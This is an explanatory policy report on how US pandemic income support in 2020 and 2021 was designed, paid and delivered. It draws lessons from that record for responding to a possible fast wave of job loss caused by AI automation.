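# Lessons from Pandemic Income Support for Responding to Fast Automation Shocks

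## What was paid out in 2020 and 2021?

Pandemic income support refers to the cash programs governments used to replace lost earnings after COVID-19 shut much of the world economy in March 2020. The main US programs were enlarged unemployment benefits, three rounds of near-universal payments and a monthly child benefit, which together cost about $1.8 trillion. Nearly all of this support had stopped by the end of 2021. The programs have drawn new interest because they are the most recent test of what a government can do when many people lose their pay at once, and some labor specialists want to prepare for a *fast automation shock*, in which artificial intelligence eliminates jobs or reduces hiring faster than workers can retrain, move or retire. Congress had to rely on the existing system in 2020, and *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn’t* (Evermore, 2026), a brief for the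 National Employment Law Project, a workers' advocacy group, treats the pandemic as a warning against waiting for a crisis before building the system to meet it.

### Regular unemployment insurance

Unemployment insurance (UI) pays a weekly cash benefit to people who lose a job through no fault of their own. The Social Security Act of 1935 authorized it and left the states to run it. There are 53 programs, including those of the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the U.S. Virgin Islands, each with its own benefit formula and time limit. The federal Department of Labor supervises them.

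The conditions for UI are broadly similar across states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fundamentals of Unemployment Compensation* (2026). Claimants must have earned enough in a recent period, usually twelve months, and must be able to work, available for work and actively looking. States usually turn away people who quit without good cause, lost their job through misconduct or refused suitable work. They also exclude the self-employed, who can include independent contractors and gig workers. These exclusions are broad, and in 2019 only around 28 percent of unemployed Americans were drawing UI at any given time, according to Boesch, Lim and Nunn's *What did and didn’t work in unemployment insurance during the pandemic* (2021). Some of the rest had used up their benefits, and others never applied.

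Most state formulas replace half of a worker's average weekly wage, up to a maximum. The *replacement rate* is the benefit as a percentage of lost pay, so someone who earned $800 a week and now draws $400 has a replacement rate of 50 percent. In January 2026, the maximum ranged from $235 a week in Mississippi to $1,152 in Washington State, before any allowance for dependents, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws* (2026). For a worker who earned a steady $1,000 a week, both states' formulas yield about $500. Washington pays that amount, but Mississippi's maximum limits the benefit to $235, a replacement rate of 24 percent. Nationally, Boesch and colleagues show replacement rates of roughly 50 percent for the lower 70 percent of earners, falling to 20 percent for the top tenth.

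In most states, benefits last up to 26 weeks. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?* lists sixteen states that paid for fewer in autumn 2026, five of which (Arkansas, Florida, Louisiana, North Carolina and Tennessee) paid for at most 12. Only Massachusetts paid for longer, up to 30 weeks. A permanent federal program called Extended Benefits adds up to 13 or 20 weeks when a state's unemployment crosses set levels, but it was not active in any state. A worker who loses a job to automation today therefore relies on much the same system as a worker did in February 2020. The average benefit in fiscal year 2025 was $464 a week, and the average claim lasted 15.4 weeks.

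Employers fund regular unemployment benefits through state payroll taxes, and a firm whose former workers draw more benefits pays a higher rate, up to a ceiling. Employers also pay a federal payroll tax of at most $42 per worker a year, which covers administration. In the emergency programs of 2020, the federal government paid for both the benefits and their administration, but states still had to run the programs.

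### What Congress added to unemployment insurance

The main law, the CARES Act of March 27, 2020, created three temporary unemployment programs, which Congress renewed in December 2020 and March 2021. *Unemployment Insurance (UI) Benefits* (Whittaker and Isaacs, 2022) sets out the rules and dates.

The most expensive program, Federal Pandemic Unemployment Compensation, added a flat *supplement* to almost every unemployment benefit. It paid $600 a week from March 29, 2020 until late July, when Congress let it lapse, and $300 a week from the end of December until early September 2021. After the lapse, President Trump used up to $44 billion of disaster funds for Lost Wages Assistance, a stopgap of $300 a week that ran out of money in early September 2020.

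Congress chose a flat sum because the states could not reprogram their computer systems in time to do what many economists and officials had wanted, which was to replace a larger share of each person's old wage. The $600 was based largely on the average earnings of people who had been unemployed before the pandemic, so total benefits exceeded the old wages of low earners and fell short of those of high earners. Under Mississippi's formula, a worker who had earned $400 a week would draw $200 plus $600, or twice the old wage, while one who had earned $1,000 would draw $835. *Lessons Learned from Expanded Unemployment Insurance during COVID-19*, by Ganong, Greig and colleagues, reports that the median recipient nationwide had a replacement rate of 50 percent under regular UI, 145 percent with the $600 and roughly 100 percent with the $300.

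*Pandemic Unemployment Assistance* (PUA) paid people whom regular UI leaves out. States first had to establish that an applicant did not qualify for regular UI. The applicant then had to give a specific COVID-related reason for being out of work, such as illness in the household or the loss of child care. The benefit followed the state's usual formula, applied to recent income of any kind, with a minimum of half the state's average weekly benefit. The supplement was added to this. Boesch and colleagues estimate that only about 40 percent of first-time PUA claimants were self-employed. The others had earned too little to qualify for regular UI, wanted part-time work, or had quit because of the virus. A freelancer whose clients had switched to software would not have met the requirement for a COVID-related reason.

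The third program, Pandemic Emergency Unemployment Compensation, gave more weeks to people who had used up their regular benefits: 13 at first, 24 from December 2020, and up to 49 from March 2021. Nobody could draw more than 49 weeks from this program or 75 from PUA, because both expired in September 2021. Many accounts instead give the statutory limits of 53 and 79 weeks. From December 2020, a small fourth program paid an extra $100 a week to people who had lost a wage job but had also earned at least $5,000 from self-employment.

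All four ended in the first week of September 2021, though 26 states had announced they would leave some or all of them earlier.

### Checks, the child credit and employer loans

The *stimulus checks*, officially Economic Impact Payments, went out whether or not the recipient had lost work. Legally, they were tax credits that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) paid in advance, and people with no earnings could receive them. In the first two rounds, single people with incomes up to $75,000 and couples with incomes up to $150,000 received the full amount, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Breaking Down $800 Billion in Economic Impact Payments*. Around 165 million Americans received money.

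Not everyone who was entitled to it did. The share of people entitled to a benefit who actually receive it is its *take-up*. Money's *228 Million People Were Eligible for Stimulus Checks* cites a Census Bureau paper that counted about 210 million adults paid in the first round; set against the 228 million of the headline, that is a take-up of about 92 percent. (The 28 percent for regular UI is a different kind of number, since most of the unemployed people it leaves out had no right to the benefit.)

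The *advance Child Tax Credit* came closest to a regular monthly income. For 2021 only, Congress raised the yearly credit from $2,000 per child to $3,600 for children under 6 and $3,000 for those aged 6 to 17. The IRS paid half of it in monthly installments from July to December, and parents claimed the other half on their tax returns. The December installment went to more than 36 million families, according to the IRS's *Families will soon receive their December advance Child Tax Credit payment* (2021).

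Congress also tried to keep people on payrolls. The Paycheck Protection Program lent money to employers, and the government generally forgave a loan in full if the employer kept or rehired its staff.

The table's costs for the three unemployment programs run to October 23, 2021 and come from *How much money did pandemic unemployment programs pay out?* (2021) by the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, a federal watchdog. The total for employer loans comes from the committee's *Download the Data*. The figures for the checks come from *Stimulus Checks* by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

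| Program | Who received it | Amount | Period | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly supplement | Almost anyone drawing an unemployment benefit | $600 a week, later $300 | March 29 to July 25, 2020; December 27, 2020 to September 4, 2021 | $439 billion |
| PUA | Self-employed, gig and other workers outside regular UI | State formula, with a floor at half the state's average benefit | February 2, 2020 to September 4, 2021 | $130 billion |
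| Extra weeks | People who had used up regular benefits | Up to 49 more weeks | March 29, 2020 to September 4, 2021 | $84 billion |
| First check | Most households, subject to income limits | Up to $1,200 per adult, $500 per child | From April 10, 2020 | $280 billion |
| Second check | As above | Up to $600 per person | From December 29, 2020 | $147.9 billion |
| Third check | As above | Up to $1,400 per person | From March 17, 2021 | $409.6 billion |
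| Advance Child Tax Credit | Families with children under 18, subject to income limits | Up to $300 or $250 per child a month | July 15 to December 15, 2021 | About $93 billion |
| Paycheck Protection Program | Employers | Forgivable loans | April 2020 to May 2021 | $811 billion |

### The scale of it

Before the pandemic, about 211,000 people a week filed a new claim for unemployment benefits. At the peak in spring 2020, 6.6 million did, compared with a previous record of 695,000 in October 1982. Continued claims, the weekly requests from people already in the system, rose from 2 million in February 2020 to about 30 million in May and June. Benefits then cost close to $120 billion a month. Ganong and colleagues estimate that benefits in the second quarter of 2020 equaled 9 percent of all employee compensation, four times the previous high.

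The thirty million claims overstated how many people were unemployed. The official count of the unemployed peaked at 23 million in April 2020 and fell to 17.6 million by June, according to AEI's *Visualizing the 1.6 Billion Weeks of Unemployment Benefit Checks*. A person who claimed several past weeks at once could be counted several times, and some people were counted under both PUA and regular UI. Other claims were fraudulent. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimates that fraud made up 11 to 15 percent of the benefits paid. Continued claims are still a fair measure of the workload at state offices, but not of how many people had lost work.

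UI paid out $572 billion in 2020, compared with $275 billion for stimulus checks. In 2021, UI fell to $340 billion, while the checks, including most of the second round and all of the third, rose to $569 billion. UI totaled $912 billion over the two years. The Labor Department's count, which the Washington Examiner reported in *Government report*, is $878 billion for April 2020 through September 2022, with $209 billion from regular UI and the rest from the pandemic programs. The two totals cover different periods, and late payments further complicate the comparison, with states still paying out $0.8 billion on old pandemic claims in fiscal year 2025.

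The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury and IRS Disburse Sixth Monthly Child Tax Credit* (2021) puts the total for all six advance Child Tax Credit installments at almost $93 billion, and GAO arrived at $93.5 billion. A widely available figure of $128 billion, from Ganong and colleagues, looks wrong. The last installment was about $16 billion, and six of that size come to less than $100 billion, so the Treasury's figure is the one to use.

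The checks and the child credit of 2020 and 2021 came to $931 billion, compared with government stimulus payments to households of $36.4 billion in 2001 and $108.4 billion in 2008 and 2009. The effect of such a sum on the economy depends on how much of it people spend, and how soon. Economists measure this with the *marginal propensity to consume* (MPC), the share of an extra dollar that a household spends within a stated period. If a family gets a $1,200 check and over the next three months spends $300 more than it otherwise would have, its three-month MPC is 0.25.

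### What other rich countries did

Many other rich countries paid people mainly through their employers. In a *job-retention scheme*, the state subsidizes wages so that workers stay on the payroll while they have little or no work. Britain covered 80 percent of furloughed workers' pay, up to £2,500 a month. Germany expanded its long-standing short-time work benefit, which started at 60 percent of lost net pay, or 67 percent for parents. Australia gave employers a flat A$1,500 per worker every two weeks. Canada also had a wage subsidy, but its best-known program resembled an emergency version of UI with most of the rules removed. From March to September 2020, it paid C$2,000 for every four weeks to employees and self-employed people who had lost their income because of the virus and had earned at least C$5,000 over the previous year.

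Furloughed workers in Britain still had jobs, while Americans on unemployment insurance (UI) had usually lost theirs, at least on paper. Many of these Americans were waiting for *recall*, the return of a laid-off worker to their former employer.

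## How would sudden job loss from AI differ from pandemic job loss?

### Whether the job comes back

Most of the people who lost work in spring 2020 expected to go back to the same employer. In its jobs report for April 2020, the Bureau of Labor Statistics classed about 18 million of the 23 million unemployed as on temporary layoff. Unemployment fell by more than 5 million over the next two months, and by late 2022 the country had more jobs than before the pandemic. For many claimants, benefits only had to cover the bills until their employers reopened. (So much recall also makes it harder to measure whether benefits slowed the search for work.)

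An employer that has automated a job has no reason to call anyone back to it. Earlier shocks give some idea of what happens to the workers. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, describe research finding that ten years after mechanical switches replaced telephone operators, the operators tended to be in lower-paying occupations or to have stopped working. Employment generally recovered in places that lost manufacturing jobs to Chinese imports in the 2000s, but almost entirely because new people entered the local labor market. Few of those who had lost jobs found new ones there.

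Someone in that position may need a new occupation, and finding one can easily take longer than the 26 weeks that regular UI lasts in most states. If the new job pays less, UI does not make up the difference. In its economic policy framework, Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude AI models, distinguishes a temporary shock from a lasting fall in the demand for labor. The first calls for aid that ends as the labor market recovers, and the second for something more permanent. Congress might have to choose a response before anyone knew which was happening, and some measures that suit a temporary shock could do harm in a lasting one by tying income more tightly to having a job.

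### Who loses work

Leisure and hospitality lost 7.7 million jobs in April 2020, almost half of the industry's total. Most were low-paid jobs that nobody could do from home. AI affects different work. Researchers call a job *exposed* if AI could do, or help with, many of its tasks. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) cites an estimate by Eloundou and colleagues that four in five US workers have jobs in which language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks. Exposure was highest in well-paid jobs that require a degree.

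Regular UI would replace a smaller share of these workers' pay, because state maximums cap benefits for high earners. An analyst in Mississippi who loses a $2,000-a-week job gets $235 a week, or 12 percent of the old wage. Adding the $600 supplement of 2020, which raised most recipients' benefits above their old pay, would bring that to only 42 percent.

Exposure scores, however, are a poor guide to who will lose a job. They measure what is technically feasible, as *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) points out, and leave out how easily a worker could move. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, tried to fill that gap with an index of adaptive capacity for 356 occupations, which together employ 96 percent of the workforce. The index includes workers' savings, age, how well their skills transfer and how dense their local labor market is,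 according to Brookings' *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt, and the other 10.6 million are less well placed. Many of the workers likely to struggle have clerical or administrative jobs.

These results are reassuring about ordinary job loss, but less so about a fast shock. Savings give people time to look for work, and transferable skills let them consider more kinds of jobs, but neither leads to a new job unless other employers are hiring. A financial analyst who could switch to accounting gains little from that option if accounting firms are cutting staff in the same year.

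Job forecasts also put less of the loss on well-paid professionals than exposure scores might suggest. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report by Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), forecasts that more than 70 percent of declining employment will be in the bottom two-fifths of the pay scale, mainly in office support, retail and sales, and transport. It estimates that about 11 million workers (between 6 million and 16 million) may have to change occupation over the next decade, and that only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. If this forecast is right, many of the people losing work would be low-paid, as in 2020, but would have no old job to return to.

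### A shock without a date

Congress passed the CARES Act two weeks after the president declared a national emergency. New unemployment claims were already breaking records, and the cause was clear. States could ask applicants for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) to give a COVID-related reason for being out of work because most people out of work could name one.

Job losses from AI are harder to date and to prove than job losses from the pandemic. A company might adopt AI, lose a large customer and face higher borrowing costs in the same year, then cut a tenth of its staff. Even its managers may not know how many of those jobs they cut because of AI. Dynan and colleagues expect officials to find it particularly hard to separate AI job losses from others, because AI affects the whole economy.

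Gradual adoption of AI could still lead to sudden job loss. The AI Frontiers commentary *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) cites research suggesting that up to 90 percent of job losses from automation occur in the first year of a recession. If AI followed that pattern, firms would keep some staff they no longer needed while business was good and lay them off in the next downturn. Unemployment would jump, as it did in 2020, but the layoffs would look like those of an ordinary recession. Congress might then plan for jobs to return when they had been permanently eliminated.

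### Lost hiring

An unemployment insurance claim starts when someone loses a job. When an employer leaves a position unfilled, the state office has no layoff to verify, and the graduate who would have taken the job usually hasn't earned enough to qualify for benefits.

The evidence from 2026 fits reduced hiring better than layoffs. In November, the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, and RAISE US, which former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. Irwin and Brown (2026) reported its findings for Axios in *1m+ missing jobs*. The US had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. The researchers concluded that most of the workers missing from those jobs had never been hired.

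The size of that gap depends on whether the old trend is the right baseline. A simple count shows a smaller change in the same direction. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. AI may explain only part of this. The researchers also point to higher interest rates and to employers reversing the pandemic hiring boom.

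In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records for millions of US workers through June 2026 and found a similar pattern among young people. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment among their peers in less exposed ones. The gap has widened steadily since they first reported it, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

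AI taking over beginners' tasks would produce this result, but so might an unrelated hiring freeze in industries where jobs exposed to AI are common, since a freeze hurts first-time job seekers most. The finding is a correlation between exposure and employment, like others reviewed in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*.

Income support for new entrants to the workforce would need different eligibility rules from unemployment insurance. Anthropic proposes monthly payments to those who cannot find work after a period of documented search, but only once unemployment reaches about 10 percent. Young people could miss out on many jobs before then.

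### Why displacement may be slow or small

Official figures for late 2026 are very different from those of 2020. Unemployment fell to 4.0 percent in November. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and that unemployment fell only because 178,000 people left the labor force. The labor force has shrunk by a million people in a year.

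This weakness may have nothing to do with AI. Job growth averaged 47,000 a month from September to November. The economist Dean Baker, in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), considers that enough to keep unemployment from rising when net immigration is close to zero. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the November report "awesomely strong", arguing that most people who want a job already have one. But hourly wages rose 3 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent, which is odd if employers are competing for scarce workers. A shrinking labor force can also hide displacement, because people who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed.

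The payroll records are better evidence that AI has caused little job loss so far. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the gap among young workers, but no sign of widespread job displacement across the economy.

The record of past forecasts also supports the skeptics. Gupta and Kumar, who expect AI agents to threaten whole occupations, concede that forecasters of automation have tended to be right about the direction and wrong about the timing. They cite Frey and Osborne's estimate that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of automation. Other researchers examined the tasks within each job and put the high-risk share at between 9 and 14 percent across rich countries.

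Dynan and colleagues give two more reasons why the effect might be small. Output per person has grown at a fairly stable rate for 150 years, even as major new technologies arrived, so AI may replace older sources of growth. The public may also resist AI. In a Pew survey, 50 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about it, and only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects AI to add 0.1 percentage point a year to productivity growth over the next decade.

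Even a large effect on jobs would do less damage if it came slowly. Some workers in a shrinking occupation would retire, and young people would choose other careers, so employers would lay off fewer people. New jobs would also have time to appear. Ramírez and colleagues think the US could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces.

### How quickly the technology is changing

These arguments rest mostly on evidence from older technologies and on what firms had done with AI by mid-2026. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, have improved very quickly. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025 to test agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. An agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent.

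In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. Two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21 percent. Thirteen months earlier, the best result was about 2.5 percent of projects.

The score does not mean that AI could do 41 percent of jobs, because a freelance project has a brief and a finished product, while many jobs also involve supervising people or dealing with whatever comes up that day. It is most relevant to freelancers, whom regular UI excludes. It also shows how quickly employment data can become outdated, since payroll records that end in June 2026 cannot capture the effect of a model released in November. Firms will need time to start using such a model, and nobody yet knows how long.

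### Four scenarios for job loss

Dynan and colleagues work through four scenarios for the next 30 years. Each adds to the CBO's projection that productivity will grow by 1.1 percent a year. (The measure is total factor productivity, or output from a given amount of labor and capital.)

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth | Reduction in workers | Who gets the extra income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Everyone gains | 0.5 points a year | None | Everyone, in proportion to income |
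| 2. Inequality rises | 0.5 points a year | None | The top fifth |
| 3. Jobs are lost and new ones emerge | 0.5 points a year | 2 percent, over a decade | The top fifth |
| 4. Major permanent displacement | 1 point a year | 6 percent, over three decades | Owners of capital in the top fifth |

In the third scenario, AI displaces workers in one occupation after another, perhaps call center workers first and some types of lawyers later. The unemployment rate ends up 1 percentage point higher than it would otherwise have been, and the share of people in the labor force ends up 1 point lower. About 3 million people are out of work because of AI at any given time. Chinese import competition, a standard example of a damaging labor-market shock, cost 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, but those losses were concentrated in particular towns, while losses from AI would be spread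 across the country.

The fourth scenario raises unemployment by 2 points and lowers participation by 4. Together, that is a loss of about 6 percent, or roughly 10 million workers in a labor force of about 170 million. US payrolls fell by twice that in April 2020 alone. The three economists chose a moderate pace for both scenarios and gave no probabilities, so neither is a forecast of a fast automation shock.

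The economy shrank in 2020, partly because businesses had to close, but in the fourth scenario it is about 35 percent larger after 30 years than it would have been without AI, even though fewer people work. More output would change how cash payments affect prices. If Congress leaves policy unchanged, federal debt ends up 49 percent of GDP lower than projected, which would leave more room to pay for support. In a fast shock, though, people could need help years before most of the extra revenue arrived.

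### When speed itself is the problem

*Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models the effect of automation's pace by holding the total amount of automation fixed and varying only its speed. In the model, AI eventually automates 35 percent of all work, and a tenth of that has already happened. Adoption follows an S-curve, slow at first, fastest in the middle and slow again at the end. Going from 10 to 90 percent of the final level takes 14.6 years on the slow path and 4.4 years on the fast one.

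The share of the workforce displaced each year is *i* × *k* × *a* × (1 − *a*), where *i* is the share of work that AI eventually takes over, *k* is the speed of adoption and *a* is the fraction of adoption that has already happened. Displacement peaks at *i* × *k* / 4, when *a* is one half. With *i* at 0.35 and a labor force of 170 million, the peak is 2.6 percent of the workforce, or about 4.5 million people a year, on the slow path (*k* = 0.30) and 8.75 percent, or about 15 million people a year, on the fast path (*k* = 1).

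Displaced workers join a queue to retrain and find new work. With no congestion, this takes about ten months on average. But instructors, training places and counselors are limited, which caps the number of people who can finish each year at *Z*. With *U* people in the queue, the number who finish per year is *Z* × (1 − e^(−1.26*U*/*Z*)). When the queue is short, nearly everyone moves at the normal speed. As it grows, the number finishing per year levels off at *Z* and each person waits longer. The main version sets *Z* at 2.6 percent of the workforce a year, just enough for the peak of the slow path. The peak of the fast path is more than three times as high.

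Some people then stop waiting and leave the labor force, for example by retiring early or going on disability benefits. Pay in the jobs displaced workers were training for also falls for a while, because so many arrive at the same time. With the same amount of automation, 8 percent of displaced workers leave the labor force for good on the slow path and 26 percent on the fast path. In a labor force of 170 million, that is about 4 million and 14 million people. Halving retraining capacity raises the shares to 24 and 45 percent.

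Each job loss also slows down everyone else in the queue. At the peak of the slow path, each additional displaced worker costs the others the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings. Doubling capacity cuts that to 0.31 years. Employers have no reason to count this cost when deciding when to automate, so firms can adopt AI faster than is good for society even when each acts sensibly.

Faster adoption also brings the benefits of AI sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates that the fast path would be worth it only if AI raised labor productivity by a further 7.2 percent in total, or by 12 percent if time outside work has no value. Estimates drawn from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, range from 4.1 to 9.4 percent, so the fast path may or may not be worth it.

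The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. Levy Yeyati took the 8 percent input from a 2024 survey of displaced workers and assumed a level of retraining capacity. Only 37,119 displaced workers received training through the main federal program in its 2024 program year, though formal training is just one way back to work. The model also assumes that all automated work displaces someone, so it leaves out the retirements and changed career choices that would soften a slow transition.

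Cash alone would not help unemployed people find work sooner, but it could affect how many keep looking. The model draws on evidence from 2007 to 2011, when longer unemployment benefits made people less likely to leave the labor force and had little effect on how quickly they found jobs.

### The two shocks compared

| | Pandemic job loss | Job loss from AI | Evidence for the AI column |
|---|---|---|---|
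| Return to the old job | Common, as most layoffs were temporary | Unlikely | Earlier technologies and import competition |
| Workers affected | Mostly low-paid, in-person workers | Office workers, perhaps more clerks than professionals | Exposure scores and forecasts |
| Timing | Within weeks, in March and April 2020 | Gradual so far, but could bunch in a recession | Payroll records and research on past recessions |
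| Cause | Obvious | Disputed | Hiring studies that also point to interest rates and earlier overhiring |
| Form of loss | Layoffs, which lead to UI claims | So far mainly lost hiring, which does not | Payroll records and job postings |
| Output | Fell | Would probably rise | Assumptions about productivity |
| Size | About 20 million jobs in one month | 3 million workers over ten years, or 10 million over thirty | Two illustrative scenarios without probabilities |

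## How fast did the money arrive, and who was missed?

In 2020, the IRS sent stimulus checks to people it already had on file. States paid unemployment insurance (UI) to people who applied, after deciding that they qualified. The checks arrived sooner and missed fewer eligible people, but they also went to millions of households that had lost no income. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 84 percent of American adults received a first-round check, while 16 percent received UI between March and December 2020.

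### Two delivery routes

The IRS calculated each stimulus payment from the income and children listed on a household's latest tax return, then sent the money to the bank account on file. Most people did not have to do anything. The IRS used Social Security and veterans' records to pay many retired and disabled people who file no return. When it had no account number, it mailed a paper check or a debit card, which took longer. By June 3, 2020, it had sent 159 million payments, 120 million of them by direct deposit.

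A UI claim takes more steps. The worker applies online or by phone. The state looks up the worker's past wages in employers' quarterly reports, checks that they are high enough, and uses them to set the benefit. It also normally asks the former employer why the job ended. Once the state approves the claim, the worker must confirm each week that they are still out of work. In 2020, states dropped the usual one-week wait and the job-search requirement, and many relaxed their checks with employers, which made fraud easier.

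PUA was even harder to deliver. Employers don't file wage reports for freelancers, so applicants had to document their own income. Many states also made them apply for regular UI first and wait for a rejection.

The Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General asked states how long they took to make their first CARES Act payments, and about 50 states and territories answered (*COVID-19*, 2021). The table shows their averages alongside the dates of the three stimulus checks.

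| Payment | Days from law to first payment |
|---|---|
| First stimulus check | 14 |
| Second stimulus check | 2 |
| Third stimulus check | 6 |
| $600 supplement | 25 (state average) |
| PUA | 38 (state average) |
| Extra weeks of benefits | 50 (state average) |

States varied widely around these averages, taking from 3 to 111 days to start one of the programs. Boesch and colleagues report that Texas made its first PUA payment in 16 days and Kentucky in 77. States typically get two years to adapt to a new federal policy, so even 77 days was quick by comparison.

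The IRS got faster with practice, but states had to reprogram their computers whenever Congress changed the rules. The IRS began sending stimulus checks within two days of the December 2020 law. The same law renewed the unemployment programs, but benefits paused while states updated their systems. Lost Wages Assistance, the $300 stopgap of summer 2020, ran out of money before half the states had it running, according to Evermore.

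### Late payments in 2020

A state's first payment shows when a program started, but most claimants waited longer. The federal standard for regular UI is for 87 percent of new claimants to receive their first payment within 14 or 21 days, depending on the state. Before the pandemic, states made nearly all first payments within 21 days. In May 2020, Mississippi made 20.7 percent within that time. August was the worst month nationally, when the median state made 54 percent of first payments on time. By April 2021 the median had recovered to 80 percent, but some states were still far behind. In May 2021, Ohio made 34 percent of first payments on time, compared with 96 percent in Rhode Island.

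PUA claimants waited longest. The inspector general measured 12 states against the 21-day standard, which did not formally cover the new programs. None of the nine states with usable PUA data met the standard.

Bank records also show how many weeks claimants waited, because a late first payment includes back pay. Ganong and colleagues report that first payments in 2019 contained about two weeks of benefits. In 2020, they contained about three weeks for regular UI and six or seven for PUA. These figures leave out anyone who gave up or never received a payment.

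States had paid 14 percent of the year's initial claims by the end of March 2020 and 47 percent by the end of April, but only 56 percent by the end of August. Not all of the unpaid claims were delayed. Some applicants did not qualify, some went back to work before their money came, and some claims were duplicates or fraudulent.

In April 2020, nearly every state's computer system crashed under the load, according to Evermore. Surveys suggest that some unemployed people could not file a claim. People who waited a month longer for their money cut spending by 10 percentage points more than those who waited less than a month. The inspector general also collected press reports of hardship, including one about a man who lost his home and car before he received a payment.

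Old computers were a large part of the problem, and they were also the reason Congress settled for a flat supplement. Nextgov's *Legacy tech hindered delivery of unemployment benefits during the pandemic, IG finds* (2021) reports from the same audit that states with modernized systems started the new programs "significantly faster". This is a correlation, and states that had invested in computers may have been better run in other ways. In earlier modernization projects, performance had fallen and denials had risen at first. The inspector general also blamed a shortage of staff, and state officials complained of late and unclear federal guidance.

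### Who applied and who received benefits

The best survey of applicants is the Household Pulse Survey, which the Census Bureau ran online. The Bureau of Labor Statistics combined about 776,000 responses from August to December 2020. It estimated that 52 million adults had applied for UI since March and that 40 million, or 77 percent of applicants, had received it. The rest included people the state had refused and people still waiting.

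| Group | Applied | Received | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household income under $25,000 | 28.1% | 19.6% | 70.4% |
| Household income $100,000 to $149,999 | 16.0% | 13.2% | 83.1% |
| Black | 28.5% | 20.4% | 72.8% |
| Hispanic | 25.1% | 18.7% | 75.6% |
| White | 19.4% | 15.0% | 78.2% |
| Asian | 22.0% | 18.0% | 82.9% |
| Less than high school (age 25 and over) | 24.9% | 16.8% | 68.8% |
| Bachelor's degree (age 25 and over) | 16.8% | 13.4% | 80.8% |

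Poorer and less educated people were more likely to receive benefits because they were more likely to lose work, but their applications were less likely to succeed. One likely reason is that low earners more often fall short of the minimum earnings for regular UI. PUA was meant to cover them, but it required a separate and slower claim.

The share of applicants who succeeded also varied by state, from 64 percent in Arkansas to 87 percent in Rhode Island. States that had covered a larger share of their unemployed in 2019 had higher success rates in 2020, even though the federal government had made eligibility much more uniform. This was true even among states with similar unemployment. States with more applicants did not have lower success rates, so the volume of applications probably doesn't explain the gap. But the survey started in August, so it could have missed problems that states had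 fixed by then.

Among 25- to 54-year-olds who were out of work because the pandemic had led their employer to close or lay them off, 24 percent had not filed a claim, about 61 percent had received benefits at some point, and most of the rest had applied without success so far.

Many people who don't apply for unemployment insurance (UI) wrongly believe they are ineligible. In *Understanding Disparities in Unemployment Insurance Recipiency*, Forsythe and Yang (2022) found that 32 percent of workers who probably qualified in 2018 said they had not applied because they were ineligible. The figure fell to 19 percent in 2020, when almost anyone who had lost a job involuntarily could qualify for some form of benefits. Union members were less likely to be misinformed, as were people in states where UI had traditionally reached more of the unemployed. But telling people about the program may not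 be enough. In an earlier experiment, information about eligibility seems to have reduced applications, apparently because people learned benefits were lower than they had thought.

### Why the surveys disagree with the payment records

Forsythe and Yang also found that only 36 percent of probably eligible workers reported receiving benefits in 2020 and 2021, a small increase from 27 percent in 2018. Their figure is lower than the 61 percent above partly because their main survey asked about the previous two weeks, while the Household Pulse Survey asked about any benefits since March.

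A bigger problem is that people underreport UI in surveys. Larrimore, Mortenson and Splinter (2023), in *Unemployment Insurance in Survey and Administrative Data*, compared survey answers with tax records and found that major surveys missed more than half of all UI benefits. The Federal Reserve's *Unemployment Insurance in Survey and Administrative Data, Accessible Data* (2022) lists 45.4 million recipients in the tax records for 2020 and 23.6 million in the Current Population Survey, the government's main source on unemployment. The Household Pulse Survey's 40 million is much closer to the tax records. Those records have errors too, because thieves claimed benefits in other people's names and the victims were sent tax forms for money they never received.

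*Unemployment Insurance Recipiency During the Covid-19 Pandemic* (Forsythe 2023) later corrected for underreporting by using actual payments, adjusted for fraud. The paper estimates that 88 percent of eligible people received benefits in the first year of the pandemic. The rate was 98 percent for regular UI and 76 percent for PUA.

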